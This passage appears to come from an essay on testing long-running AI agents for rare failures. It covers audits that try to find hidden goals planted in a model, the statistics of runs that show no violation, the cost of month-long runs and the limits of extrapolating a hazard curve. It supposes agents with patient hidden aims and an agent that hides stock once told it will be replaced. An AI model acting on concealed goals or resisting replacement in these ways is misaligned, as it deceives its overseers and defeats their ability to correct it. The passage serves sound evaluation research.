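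The planted goals make it possible to put a value on finding nothing. Suppose that if the discontinuity view is right, the trained versions have patient hidden aims that are as hard to find as the planted ones. If the reviewers found eight of the nine planted goals, they would miss a real aim about 11% of the time, and a clean result would move even odds to 90% for the smooth view. If they found only three, they would miss it 67% of the time, and the same clean result would give 60%. (Both figures assume no false alarms, and natural aims may be harder to find than planted ones.)

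### What money cannot buy

An agent that takes a step every three seconds would finish 10,000 steps in about eight hours and about 860,000 in a month of continuous work. A month-long depot run on GPT-6 Astra would cost about \$41,000, so a large developer could afford twenty. If none of the twenty runs had a violation, the true rate of violations could still be as high as 14% per run.

Runs of even a week are rare. For *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, Prime Intellect had 18 frontier models try to improve the training of a small language model, and some of the best runs lasted from two days to almost nine. There were 153 runs in total, or eight or nine per model. Eight runs without a violation would still be consistent with a violation rate of up to 31%. Experiments with simulated time also have small samples. *Emergence World* (2026) let groups of ten agents live together for 15 days, partly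 to see whether their early behaviour predicted what they did later. It ran each set-up several times but gave figures for one representative run of each, because the numbers varied from run to run.

More computers allow more runs at once, but they can't shorten a year-long run in the real world. During that year, at the recent pace, the time horizons of new models would grow about sevenfold, and by the end most people would have stopped using the model being tested.

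An agent would usually need less than a month for a task that takes a *person* a month. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, estimates that frontier models complete tasks at their 50% time horizon for about 3% of what a person would cost. At \$150 an hour, a month of human work costs about \$24,000, so once models can do half of such tasks, an attempt might cost around \$700. The main expense would be measuring how long the tasks take people. Timing three people on each of 20 month-long tasks would cost over \$1.4 million, and some of the people would fail or give up.

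### How far to extrapolate

If the hazard follows a smooth curve in runs of up to one week, a break by one year becomes less likely, but a substantial chance remains. Suppose someone initially gives a 50% chance to a break somewhere between an hour and a year, and considers it equally likely to fall in any tenfold stretch of that range. An hour to a week is a factor of 168, which covers 56% of the range on a logarithmic scale. If the runs were certain to reveal any break in that part, the smooth curve lowers the overall chance of a break from 50% to 30%. That 30% consists of about 11% for a break between a week and a month and 19% for one between a month and a year.

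Fitting the hazard curve more precisely would not help, because data from before a bend contain little information about it. METR gives this as a reason for not fitting a levelling-off curve to the growth of time horizons. The early part of such a curve looks exponential, so tiny differences in the data lead to very different forecasts of where the growth will stop.

A forecasting method deserves more trust once it has passed a test. If a developer used one-hour runs to make a forecast, fixed it in advance, and found that it held for ten-hour and 100-hour runs, it would be reasonable to use the same method for runs of a few weeks, with monitoring and a limit on the damage the agent could do. But a year is about 90 times as long as 100 hours, and the method would have passed only one test over a comparable range, from one hour to 100. A single success is weak evidence when a failure could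 be serious. The developer should therefore lengthen the runs in steps, score the forecast at each step, and begin in fields where mistakes do little harm.

Even a short extrapolation is defensible only for the same model, with the same software and similar work. Longer projects bring events that short ones may never include, such as passwords expiring, the manager who set the rules leaving, or the developer announcing a newer model that will take over the job. Researchers can put many of these events into a short run. In the depot, they could announce the agent's replacement at step 50 and see whether it starts hiding stock. Each event tested this way removes one reason to expect a sudden change in longer runs. An aim that the agent can pursue only after a year of trust is much harder to stage, so conclusions about such aims still can't extend past the length of the longest real run.
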